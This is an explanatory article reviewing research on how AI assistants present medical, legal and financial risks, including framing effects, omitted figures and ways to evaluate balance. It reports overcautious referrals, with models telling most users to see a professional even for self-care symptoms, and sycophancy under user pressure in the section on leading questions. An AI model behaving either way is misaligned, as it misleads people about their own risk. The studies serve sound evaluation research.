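An assistant often has even less evidence about a legal claim than a small study would provide. For the £60,000 claim with a £20,000 offer, it may have no sound basis for estimating the chance of winning, but it can calculate the chance above which going to court pays more on average than accepting the offer. Ignoring costs, that threshold is one in three. If losing would also cost £10,000 in legal fees, it rises to about 43%, since 0.43 × £60,000 − 0.57 × £10,000 is roughly £20,000. The person can then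 ask a lawyer whether the chance is clearly above that level, which is easier to answer than what the exact chance is. Someone who couldn't afford to lose the £10,000 might still take the offer even with a 60% chance of winning.

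## How do AI assistants present risks now?

Since OpenAI's and Anthropic's principles allow a model to leave out the baseline, researchers have to study models' answers to find out what users are told. Newer models have replaced most of the models researchers tested, so the results mainly describe how assistants answered in 2024, 2025 and early 2026.

### Asking what "rare" means

Someone who reads in a leaflet that a side effect is "rare" may ask an AI assistant how many people it affects. In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions like this. They gave each model 800 prompts covering ten words, such as "rare", "possible" and "likely", and varied how serious the condition was and whether the person sounded anxious.

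Most answers contained no number. ChatGPT-4o failed to give one 93.5% of the time, Gemini 93.0%, Grok 76.1% and Claude 30.9%. Anxious wording in a patient's question made the answer 69% longer but multiplied the odds of getting no number by 4.6. A serious condition multiplied those odds by about 3. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, a majority of people preferred numbers, either alone or with words.

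An assistant could easily give the definition of "rare" that European leaflets use for side effects and say when it applies. One reason not to give a number is that the assistant may not know who used the word or how. The definition is different for a "rare disease" in the US, which is one that affects fewer than about 1 person in 1,650, according to Vanderbilt Health's summary of the study.

In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues told the models to answer with a single probability. The table shows the models' average answers to calm questions about mild conditions, beside the official European ranges and ordinary people's average estimates from earlier studies.

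| Word | Official range | Ordinary people | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% |

ChatGPT-4o's figure for "rare" is about 50 times the official maximum but about half of what ordinary people guess, so the answer could improve someone's estimate and still be badly wrong. Claude and Gemini gave similar figures for some words that should differ in meaning. Claude put "uncommon" at 15.0% and "common" at 16.5%, and Gemini put "common" at 65.5% and "very common" at 70.0%.

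Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models' readings were closer to ordinary people's than to the official ranges. This is clearly true of Gemini's reading of "common" but not of Claude's, which was only 6.5 points above the official maximum. In 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word, the average also changed significantly with the anxious wording or the seriousness of the condition, though neither affects what "rare" means in a leaflet.

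The study tested how four models interpret these words, but a model might use them differently when it describes a risk itself. The study also didn't test the models that have since replaced those four.

### Percentages that disappear

A model can leave out the right numbers even when it has been given them. In December 2024, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews gave ChatGPT-4 documents about six medical procedures and asked it to explain the risks to an average patient in simple language (*Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*). They later repeated the test with GPT-5 and got consistent results.

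When the model had only a scientific paper to work from, it removed every percentage. The paper on chemotherapy reported weakness in 95% of patients, fatigue in 90% and nausea in 77%. The model wrote that patients "may feel very tired or weak, have nausea, vomiting, or lose their hair". A reader couldn't tell whether these effects happen to almost everyone or to only a few people.

The researchers then uploaded the paper together with an article written for patients and made the same request. The answer included nothing that was only in the paper. In a second request, they named both files and allowed the model to include details from the paper that would "enhance clarity or add important risk information". The answer then included 94% of the details they were looking for, including percentages and side effects that the patient article had left out, such as memory problems in 14% of patients.

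The second request didn't ask for percentages, so the model could evidently include them in a simple explanation but didn't by default. The test was small, though, and a second person checked the scoring for only one of the six procedures. Most patients also wouldn't know which paper to upload, or that they had to mention it by name.

Even copying the percentages wouldn't have made the account balanced. A reader told that 95% of people having chemotherapy feel weak still doesn't know how many would have felt weak from the cancer alone.

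### Simpler questions, thinner answers

Some people get less information than others because of how they write. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 60 low-risk health questions, such as one about the age limits for the HPV vaccine, in 72 ways each, making 4,320 prompts. The versions varied in language (English or Chinese), formality and apparent health literacy, which is the ability to understand and use health information. The low-literacy versions asked for the same information in less technical and less organised language.

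Xu and colleagues found that five AI models left out more of the important content when a question suggested that the user had low health literacy. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B, and used GPT-5.4-mini to grade the omissions in each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Two medically trained researchers found no factual errors in the 230 answers they checked.

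The difference was small, between 0.08 and 0.15 points for formal questions in English. The best model (DeepSeek) scored about 0.8 points higher than the worst (Llama), so the choice of assistant mattered more than the phrasing. Still, the lower-scoring answers went to the people who were probably least able to notice missing information and ask about it. Some shortening might help them, but the graders had instructions to penalise missing substance, not simple wording.

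Prompting the models to keep the medical content constant and adapt only the language reduced the omissions for most of them, by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen. Because the questions mostly concerned mechanisms, criteria and next steps, *MIRA* doesn't show whether people who write simply are also less likely to be told the probability of a harm.

### Summaries that change the tone

Assistants often answer by summarising other people's text, and the summary can sound more positive or more negative than the original. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. A fifth model labelled each original and its summary as positive, negative or neutral. The labels differed in about 22% of cases, and in 26.5% in the published version, which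 tested a partly different set of models.

The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. Interviews often changed from negative to neutral, but nearly as many changed from neutral to negative. *Soft Deception by Design*, a field study of AI summaries of hotel reviews, found that the summaries were more positive than the reviews on average, with the widest gap for badly rated hotels. If models tend to soften strong opinions, that would explain much of this, but not why neutral interviews became negative. Softening is worrying in summaries of safety information because it may make a serious warning sound routine.

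Alessa and colleagues also chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone of the original reviews, and showed 70 people either the summaries or the originals. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading the summaries, compared with 52% after reading the originals. Both UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* and the abstract of the published paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), describe customers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%. Since the researchers chose extreme examples, an ordinary summary would probably have a much smaller effect.

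Telling Llama 3 8B not to alter the sentiment of the text made little difference in Alessa and colleagues' experiments. The rate of changes fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews and rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews. All the models in these experiments were old or fairly small, and the best-known was GPT-3.5-turbo. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested more models, 27 in all, on summarising news stories. The models' summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis or omission, than summaries by people, and the rates were higher for science and public health.

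A change in tone is only a rough sign that a text presents risk differently. A summary could keep a leaflet's tone but omit the one side effect that matters to the reader.

### Answers about money

In 2026, Which?, a UK consumer organisation, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Copilot and Perplexity 15 common questions about personal finance. When it asked how equity release (a way for older homeowners to get money out of their homes) works, all five pointed out the risks. When it asked for investment tips, several answers left out the risks of investing and the usual advice to hold shares for at least five years.

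The topic may explain the difference. Web pages about equity release usually discuss its drawbacks, so an assistant that summarises them will include those drawbacks. Pages of investment tips are often written to encourage people to invest, and one of Google's sources was a YouTube video by an enthusiast promoting shares.

Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI got different answers when it ran its own test with web search on. The rankings do seem unstable. Perplexity came joint last in this test with 60%, but first with 71% in Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, a September 2025 test of 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights. The two tests used different questions, and the products had changed in between.

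An assistant can also mention risk and still recommend the wrong amount of it. Financial advisers have to consider both a client's willingness to take risks and their capacity to bear losses, which depends on things like income and when they need the money. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that models' recommendations depended almost entirely on how much risk people said they would tolerate. Someone who needs a house deposit in two years but says "I'm comfortable with risk" might therefore get a portfolio that suits their attitude but could easily leave them unable to buy the house.

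Models also differ in their default appetite for risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) assessed this for investment decisions in GPT, Gemini and Llama. GPT's risk appetite was moderately aggressive and varied the most, Gemini's was moderately risky but consistent, and Llama's was lower. Two people in the same position could therefore get riskier or safer suggestions just because they use different apps.

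People often give the assistant little information. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), only 40% of the prompts survey respondents wrote to ask for investment advice mentioned how much risk they wanted. Fewer than 3% of respondents named a specific investment by its ticker symbol, yet the answers sometimes recommended branded products, including Vanguard's. An assistant that names a particular fund should not describe the risk only in general terms, because it can look up the fund's risk score and past losses.

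### "You should see a doctor"

AI assistants almost always suggest getting help when they answer health questions. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025 on 227 real questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the person should consult a professional.

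The researchers rated each answer by the strongest advice in it, on a scale from no disclaimer to an urgent referral. All four models gave stronger advice when the symptoms were more urgent, as a doctor would want. However, GPT-4o, Claude and Grok each told people outright to see a professional, sometimes urgently, in 88% or 89% of their answers, and DeepSeek did so in 74%.

Human raters judged that 34% of the questions described symptoms suitable for self-care or a delayed visit. Even if GPT-4o, Claude and Grok gave a direct referral for all the remaining questions, they must also have given one for more than 60% of these. People can learn little about how serious their symptoms are from a referral that appears almost every time. GPT-4o did most of the rating and agreed only moderately with doctors when rating some models, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

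*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found the opposite trend for disclaimers. Models' warnings that their output was no substitute for medical advice became less common between 2022 and 2025. Both findings can be true, because an answer can tell someone to see a doctor without adding that the assistant isn't one. The type of question also matters. Disclaimers were almost absent from the answers to general health questions in *MIRA*, and Which? found in 2025 that answers about legal rights often lacked advice to consult a professional.

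### What people did with the answers

The largest test of whether these answers help people is a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

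People who used a model chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. They were also worse at naming the conditions, as the control group had 1.76 times their odds of identifying at least one relevant condition.

The models named a relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases when they received the full scenario directly, but in only 66% to 73% of cases when they talked with participants. This was partly because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the opening message gave only some of the necessary information, though in 7 of those 16 the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, including giving opposite advice to two people who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words.

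More information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. Fewer than 34.5% of those answers included a relevant condition, about half the rate at which the models had mentioned one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. People can't easily use a list of possible conditions unless they know how likely and how dangerous each one is.

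The trial's conversations took place between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the paper appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. More knowledge alone may not help much, because the models' knowledge of conditions wasn't the main problem in 2024. A model that asks about missing symptoms and ranks the possibilities might fix much of what went wrong.

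Testing newer models on simulated patients wouldn't reliably show how well real people would do with them. In the study, a model playing a patient in place of the participants named a relevant condition 61% of the time. Its results also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

### Warnings about the assistant

Many assistants display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". According to FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA*, 73% of people in a 2026 survey by the Financial Conduct Authority already knew that AI can give inaccurate information, so this warning adds little for them. But 32% wrongly believed they could get compensation if AI advice lost them money. A specific warning about compensation could correct that belief.

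Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested more detailed warnings in a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. Everyone read the same five health conversations, with answers GPT-5.2 had written in January. Of the participants, 116 saw only the standard one-line warning. The other 384 first read a series of cards about the ways assistants can go wrong, each with an example. Some cards focused on health, and some people also got an explanation of how language models work.

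The cards lowered average trust in assistants for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. The health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones, and the explanation of how models work had no clear extra effect. People's preference for assistants over search engines also fell for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

The cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on an assistant. Average confidence was 3.97 out of 5 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. Confidence tended to be higher with the cards among people who knew more about AI, and lower among people who didn't enjoy analytical thinking.

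Zhou and colleagues measured trust and confidence but not whether people could tell a good answer from a bad one. We can't tell from a fall in trust whether people are judging answers better, just as we can't tell whether an investment warning has improved people's decisions from the fact that fewer of them invest. Someone who comes to distrust every answer may ignore a correct instruction to go to hospital.

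Even an excellent warning of this kind couldn't replace information about the person's own risk, because "AI can make mistakes" doesn't tell them that 1 in 100 people who take the tablet get muscle problems. If 1 in 20 of an assistant's answers about medicines contained a serious error, knowing this might persuade the 58-year-old to check the answer with a pharmacist, but it wouldn't help them decide whether to take the tablet.

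The standard disclaimer is also the same under every answer, so it can't help anyone compare the risks of a tablet with those of an operation, or a start-up with a broad fund. An answer that gives only "cuts your risk by a quarter" leaves out the starting risk. Adding a disclaimer or advice to see a doctor doesn't supply that figure, although the doctor might be able to.

A warning that the assistant may be wrong is more useful when it concerns a particular figure. The assistant could say, "The 8 in 100 figure comes from a study of people mostly older than you, so your own risk may be lower. Your doctor can calculate it from your blood pressure and cholesterol." The person then knows which number to check and that the tablet may help them less than the answer suggests.

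## Does an assistant's advice change with the wording of the odds?

People often bring a probability to an assistant instead of asking for one. For example, a surgeon has told them that an operation works 60% of the time, or a lawyer has warned them of a 40% chance of getting nothing, and they want to know what to do. People choose differently when the same odds are worded as a gain or as a loss. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the wording could change their advice too. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether it does.

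### One settlement, two questions

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a set of test questions called FrameBench-HPS. GPT-5 drafted 288 decisions, and the researchers selected and edited 240 of them, 60 each about health, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. They presented each decision with four different chances of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and worded each chance in three ways, which made 2,880 prompts.

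In one example, a user is thinking of signing a settlement in a workplace dispute and asks what to do. In the gain version, the user mentions "a 60% chance that it will lead to a favorable legal outcome", and in the loss version, "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a favorable legal outcome". A third version, meant to be neutral, gives the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Since that also draws attention to the good outcome, the main comparison is between the gain and loss versions.

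Seven models answered each prompt in a new conversation. They had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", rate the risk of the action from 1 to 5, and briefly explain their answer.

The recommendation differed in 2,153 of the 6,644 gain–loss pairs in the main analysis, or 32.4%. Only 42 pairs (0.63% of all pairs) contained both a "yes" and a "no". In the other 2,111 (98% of the changes), one answer was "uncertain".

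The most common change, in 1,301 pairs, was from "uncertain" with the gain wording to "no" with the loss wording. In another 681 pairs, "yes" became "uncertain". So at least 92% of the changes made the advice more negative when the user mentioned the chance of failure. If we treat "uncertain" as the midpoint between "yes" and "no", most changes moved the advice by one step rather than the two needed for a reversal.

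The prompts also give a model good reason to start near the middle. The user considering the settlement doesn't say how much the offer is worth or what would happen if they refused it, so the model has no baseline. "Uncertain" is a sensible answer with either wording.

A change of one step can still matter, because a user who hears "uncertain" may take the offer to a lawyer, while one who hears "no" may reject it. The explanations also changed with the wording. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the answers to the loss wording higher scores for making the action sound risky (3.51 against 3.24) and for guiding the user directly (3.55 against 3.23).

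Sher and McKenzie's argument about speakers' choice of words could justify some of this variation. A user who mentions the 40% chance of failure may be worried about it, and a good adviser would notice. But the adviser could ask about the worry without changing the recommendation, and the user may only be repeating the lawyer's wording.

### Separating wording from chance

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some pairs would have differed even if the wording had no effect. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and put each question to three of the models three times. Answers disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34.3% when the wordings were opposite. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement between opposite wordings, at least for these three models.

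| Model | Advice changed, main test | Yes–no reversals, main test | Advice changed, conversational retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | not tested |

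GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive to wording in both tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places. The retest used different phrasing and fewer scenarios, so it's hard to say why they swapped. The table is better evidence that all seven models are sensitive to wording than of how they rank.

The loss wording raised the average risk rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. This may be because the loss wording puts a large number next to failure in the first case ("80% chance that it will not") and a small one in the second.

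### Two remedies

Zhang and colleagues then tried two ways of making the advice more consistent, using the same 32 scenarios and three models. The first, which they call probability canonicalization, replaces the user's figure with a standard sentence that gives both complementary probabilities. Whether the user mentioned a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure, the sentence gives a 60% chance of a positive outcome and a 40% chance of no positive outcome.

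The second remedy keeps the user's wording and adds an instruction for the model to work out both probabilities first, then base its advice on them and the facts of the case, not on whether the outcome sounds positive or negative.

| What the model received | Advice changed | Extra risk rating with loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| The user's wording only | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Both probabilities in a standard sentence | 6.7% | −0.01 |
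| The user's wording and an instruction to look past it | 22.8% | 0.15 |

The standard sentence worked about as well as anything could, since the remaining 6.7% disagreement is close to the disagreement between repeated answers to one wording. This was almost guaranteed, because the replacement makes the gain and loss prompts identical, so any remaining differences are chance. The result therefore doesn't show that the models stopped reacting to wording. The standard sentence also always puts success first, and order alone can influence people. If it influences models too, their advice would be consistent but always biased in the same direction.

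The instruction is the better test of whether a model can correct for framing by itself. The models mostly couldn't, since about two-thirds of the changes remained.

A company could build the first remedy into an assistant by having it restate the user's odds both ways before giving advice. This is easy when a lawyer has put the chance of winning at 60%, but harder when a surgeon has said that 1 patient in 10 gets an infection and 8 in 10 are pleased with the result, because those figures describe different outcomes and each must be restated separately.

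Another approach has the model write the opposite wording itself. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) studied social stereotypes, where a question might ask who is better at something or who is worse. In one of its tests, the question gives too little information to choose between two people, so the correct answer is "unknown". Small models chose the stereotyped person more often when the question was negative. On disability questions, Llama 3.2 3B's bias score was −13 with positive wording and 28 with negative wording, where 0 means no bias towards or against the stereotype.

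DeFrame takes four calls to the model instead of one. The model answers the question, rewrites it in the opposite frame, uses both versions to write a guideline for a fair and consistent answer, and revises its first answer. In that test, this reduced the gap between wordings by 92% on average and bias by 93%. Simpler instructions to be fair often reduced bias without closing the gap, much like the instruction in FrameBench-HPS. Lim and colleagues ran their main tests on models far smaller than those behind popular assistants. None of the questions involved odds, so DeFrame is promising but untested for risk questions.

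### Reading more before choosing

More information about the options might also make the wording less important. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested this with four problems modelled on the 600-lives problem, one each about people, money, equipment and forest. Before choosing, a model could read some of seven cards on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case, with a limit of two, three or four cards.

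The six models made 11,519 choices. The table shows how many percentage points more often they chose the certain option with gain wording than with loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
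| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, most of these gaps were at least as large as the 50-point gap in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment. With cards, the gap shrank in most models, but GPT-4o-mini's fell at two cards and then rose above its starting level.

Chandramouli and Gernand give several reasons why the extra information may not explain the whole improvement. The format of the task also changed, because models answered immediately when there were no cards but had to choose cards first when there were. Most of the details on the cards, such as delays and unknown side effects, counted against the gamble, so they could have pushed a model towards the certain option without making it less sensitive to wording. The cards also contained both kinds of wording. For example, the worst-case card for the outbreak has the phrase "400 people are not saved" for the option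 that saves 200 people.

That last point resembles Kühberger's finding that the framing effect disappears in people when the certain option mentions both the saved and the unsaved. Mentioning both can't be enough for every model, though. When GPT-4o-mini could open four cards, it opened the worst-case card in 95% of runs and the benefits card in 86%. It had usually seen both wordings, along with several reasons not to gamble, but with loss wording it still gambled about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the three models whose choices became steadier with Zhang and colleagues' standard sentence. Replacing a one-sided description may therefore work better than adding information to it.

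Most of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one prompt, in which 400 people "will die for certain". The prompt closely resembles the 600-lives problem, which may have been in these models' training data, but its explicit mention of death could also explain the gap. Without cards, rewording a problem while keeping the same frame changed one model's gap by as much as 50 points, so a test with only one wording can be badly misleading.

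### Questions that lean towards an answer

A question can suggest an answer without mentioning any odds. For *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,614 pairs of questions about medical treatments, such as how effective a treatment is and how ineffective it is. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both questions in each pair from the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model then judged whether the two answers reported the same conclusion about the treatment.

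The models' answers to the positive and negative questions agreed in 72.0% of pairs. When the models answered the positive question twice, the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time, so the wording accounts for only about 4 percentage points of disagreement. That is much smaller than the effect in FrameBench-HPS, perhaps because the models had evidence to summarise and didn't have to recommend anything. Part of the 4 points may not come from framing, because Yun and colleagues didn't repeat the negative question, and answers to it may vary more.

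The gap was wider, at about 8 points, when the user kept pressing. In these conversations, the user cited a friend's experience, sought agreement that the treatment was safe or dangerous, and finally thanked the assistant for recommending it or advising against it, regardless of what the assistant had said. The wider gap probably reflects both sensitivity to wording and sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. Using technical terms instead of plain language made no clear difference.

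Two answers to the same question, based on the same documents, disagreed almost a quarter of the time. For a patient, this baseline may be the more worrying number, though some of those disagreements may be mistakes by the model that judged the answers.

### Why gambles gave a different result

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) seems to contradict FrameBench-HPS. It tested 20 models on choices between money gambles. Conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, but reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, were not. These reasoning models included GPT-5.1, yet the closely related GPT-5 changed its advice in a third of the FrameBench-HPS pairs.

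The two experiments use the word "framing" for different things. In one of the gambles, a model chooses between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain $3,500. In the loss version, the choice is between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. The two versions have different outcomes, rather than describing the same outcome in different words. The gamble is worth $4,000 on average in the first version and −$4,000 in the second, so a model that maximises the average payoff should take the gamble in the first and the certain loss in the second. Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if its choice switches in this way.

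| | Gambles (Ge and colleagues) | Advice (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the versions | Wins become equally large losses | One chance, described by success or by failure |
| Allowed answers | A or B | Yes, no or uncertain |
| Can arithmetic settle it? | Yes, by comparing average payoffs | Usually not |
| Runs in the main test | Ten per prompt | One per prompt |
| OpenAI's reasoning model | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 |

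Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both experiments. It was one of the steady reasoning models in the gambles, but its advice changed in 32.6% of pairs in the main FrameBench-HPS test, so a difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 can't be the whole explanation. The most likely explanation is that reasoning models can avoid being swayed by the wording when a question gives them something to calculate, which the workplace settlement doesn't. Ge and colleagues' comparison of related open models supports this, because training in mathematical reasoning separated the steady models from the others.

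The allowed answers probably matter too, because most changes in FrameBench-HPS were to or from "uncertain", which a choice between A and B rules out. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) showed that a forced choice can hide a large framing effect. They tested Jev, a specialised model that returns a probability for each option as well as a choice. On a version of the classic framing problem, Jev chose the certain option 100% of the time with gain wording and 97% with loss wording, but the probability it gave the gamble rose by about 34 percentage points from gain to loss wording. In a rewritten version of the problem, the effect reversed, and that probability fell by about 11 points.

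More reasoning doesn't seem to help much when the question calls for judgement. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) compared reasoning models with matched versions that answered directly, on 30 business decisions designed to reveal six kinds of bias. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, were no less biased overall, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias. Only five of the decisions involved framing, and on those the models shifted in the opposite direction from people. Kraishan also cites earlier work in which two reasoning models resisted framing better than others. Researchers could settle the question by adding amounts of money to the FrameBench-HPS scenarios, removing the "uncertain" option, and checking which change makes the reasoning models steady.

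### Steady advice can still be bad

None of these experiments included the strongest general models of late 2026. Those models may do better, but the results give no reason to assume so, since GPT-5 changed its advice more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

A model could also pass every one of these consistency tests and give terrible advice. It would pass if it answered "uncertain" to all 2,880 prompts, or if it always told users to put $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's start-up, even when the chance of success was 20%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured consistency, not correctness. Most of their scenarios have no correct answer to check against, because they leave out what the user values and can afford.

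The models that chose consistently in the gambles did so because they maximised the average payoff, which isn't always what a person needs. If the £60,000 legal claim had a 40% chance of success, its average payoff would be £24,000 before costs, so such a model would recommend rejecting the £20,000 offer whether the user mentioned the chance of winning or of losing. That would be bad advice for someone who needs the £20,000 to keep their home.

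## How can balance be measured in a model's answers?

A full evaluation needs several kinds of test, because checking an answer for the six properties of a balanced account doesn't show whether its numbers are right or whether readers understand it. The table lists four layers of evaluation, each with its own score.

| Layer | Score | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required elements | Points earned ÷ points available | Rubrics for health answers, such as HealthBench | A rubric for the six properties |
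| Numbers | How many times too large or too small each figure is | Counts of how many source figures an answer keeps | Separate scores for overstatement and understatement |
| Paired questions | Disagreement between opposite wordings − disagreement between repeats | FrameBench-HPS and similar tests of advice | Comparing the figures in the two answers as well |
| Readers | Share correct after this answer − share correct after a control answer | Regulators' tests of documents and warnings | The same test on assistants' answers about risk |

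### Are the required elements there?

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known rubric test of health answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes its 5,000 conversations, which OpenAI developed with 262 physicians in 60 countries. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer to each one, 48,562 in all, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a model decides whether the answer meets it:

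rubric score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Faults receive negative points. A rubric for the invented tablet might give 5 points for the baseline, 5 for the absolute change and 3 for an alternative, and subtract 6 for giving only a relative change. An answer with the baseline and the absolute change would score 10 out of 13, or 77%. An answer that said "cuts your risk by a quarter" and suggested exercise as an alternative would score (3 − 6) ÷ 13, or −23%.

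The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that HealthBench grades accuracy, completeness, communication, context awareness and instruction-following. Its themes include emergencies, uncertainty and asking for missing context, all of which bear on risk. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company's physicians look for answers that sound too confident. A criterion for one conversation may well require a particular figure, but no theme covers whether the reader can see the chance of an outcome with and without the action. An answer such as "The benefit varies, so ask your doctor" could do well on uncertainty without telling the 58-year-old how large the benefit is.

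The successors use the same approach. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations covering consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). MentalHealthBench has 1,215 conversations in eleven languages, and 39% of its criteria are penalties.

The wording of a criterion can change the score considerably. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) took HealthBench Professional criteria that give full points for "at least one of the following", split each into separate items with equal shares of the points, and had the same grader mark the same answers again. Scores in the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by about 19 points, because answers could now earn partial credit. The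 ranking of six models didn't change, so combining items in one criterion matters less for choosing between models than for deciding whether one is good enough.

A balance rubric could easily give full marks to an incomplete answer. If a criterion accepted "at least one of baseline, absolute change and time horizon", an answer that said "over ten years" would get full marks without giving the baseline or the absolute change.

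### Two answers with the same mark

Out of 1,000 people like the 58-year-old, 80 have a heart attack within ten years if they don't take the tablet and 60 if they do. The tablet causes muscle problems in 10 out of 1,000. Suppose two assistants get these figures wrong.

The reassuring answer reads, "Of 1,000 people like you, 80 have a heart attack within ten years without this tablet, and only 40 do with it. About 5 get muscle problems because of it."

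The alarming answer reads, "Of 1,000 people like you, 80 have a heart attack within ten years without this tablet, and 70 still do with it. About 20 get muscle problems because of it."

Both answers give a baseline and an absolute change, use one denominator and time horizon, and put the heart attacks first. Neither gives the number of people who avoid a heart attack, mentions an alternative or describes the evidence. Each answer scores 3 out of 6 on a rubric with one point per property.

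The second layer compares each figure with the source:

error = log₂(figure in the answer ÷ figure in the source)

An error of 1 means that the answer doubled the correct figure, −1 means that it halved the figure, and 0 means that it got the figure right. Doubling and halving count as equally large mistakes because the error is a logarithm. Overstatement equals the error when the error is positive, and 0 otherwise. Understatement equals the absolute value of the error when the error is negative, and 0 otherwise.

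| | Reassuring answer | Alarming answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 (source: 20) | 40 | 10 |
| Muscle problems caused per 1,000 (source: 10) | 5 | 20 |
| Benefit: overstatement / understatement | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Harm: overstatement / understatement | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average size of error | 1 | 1 |

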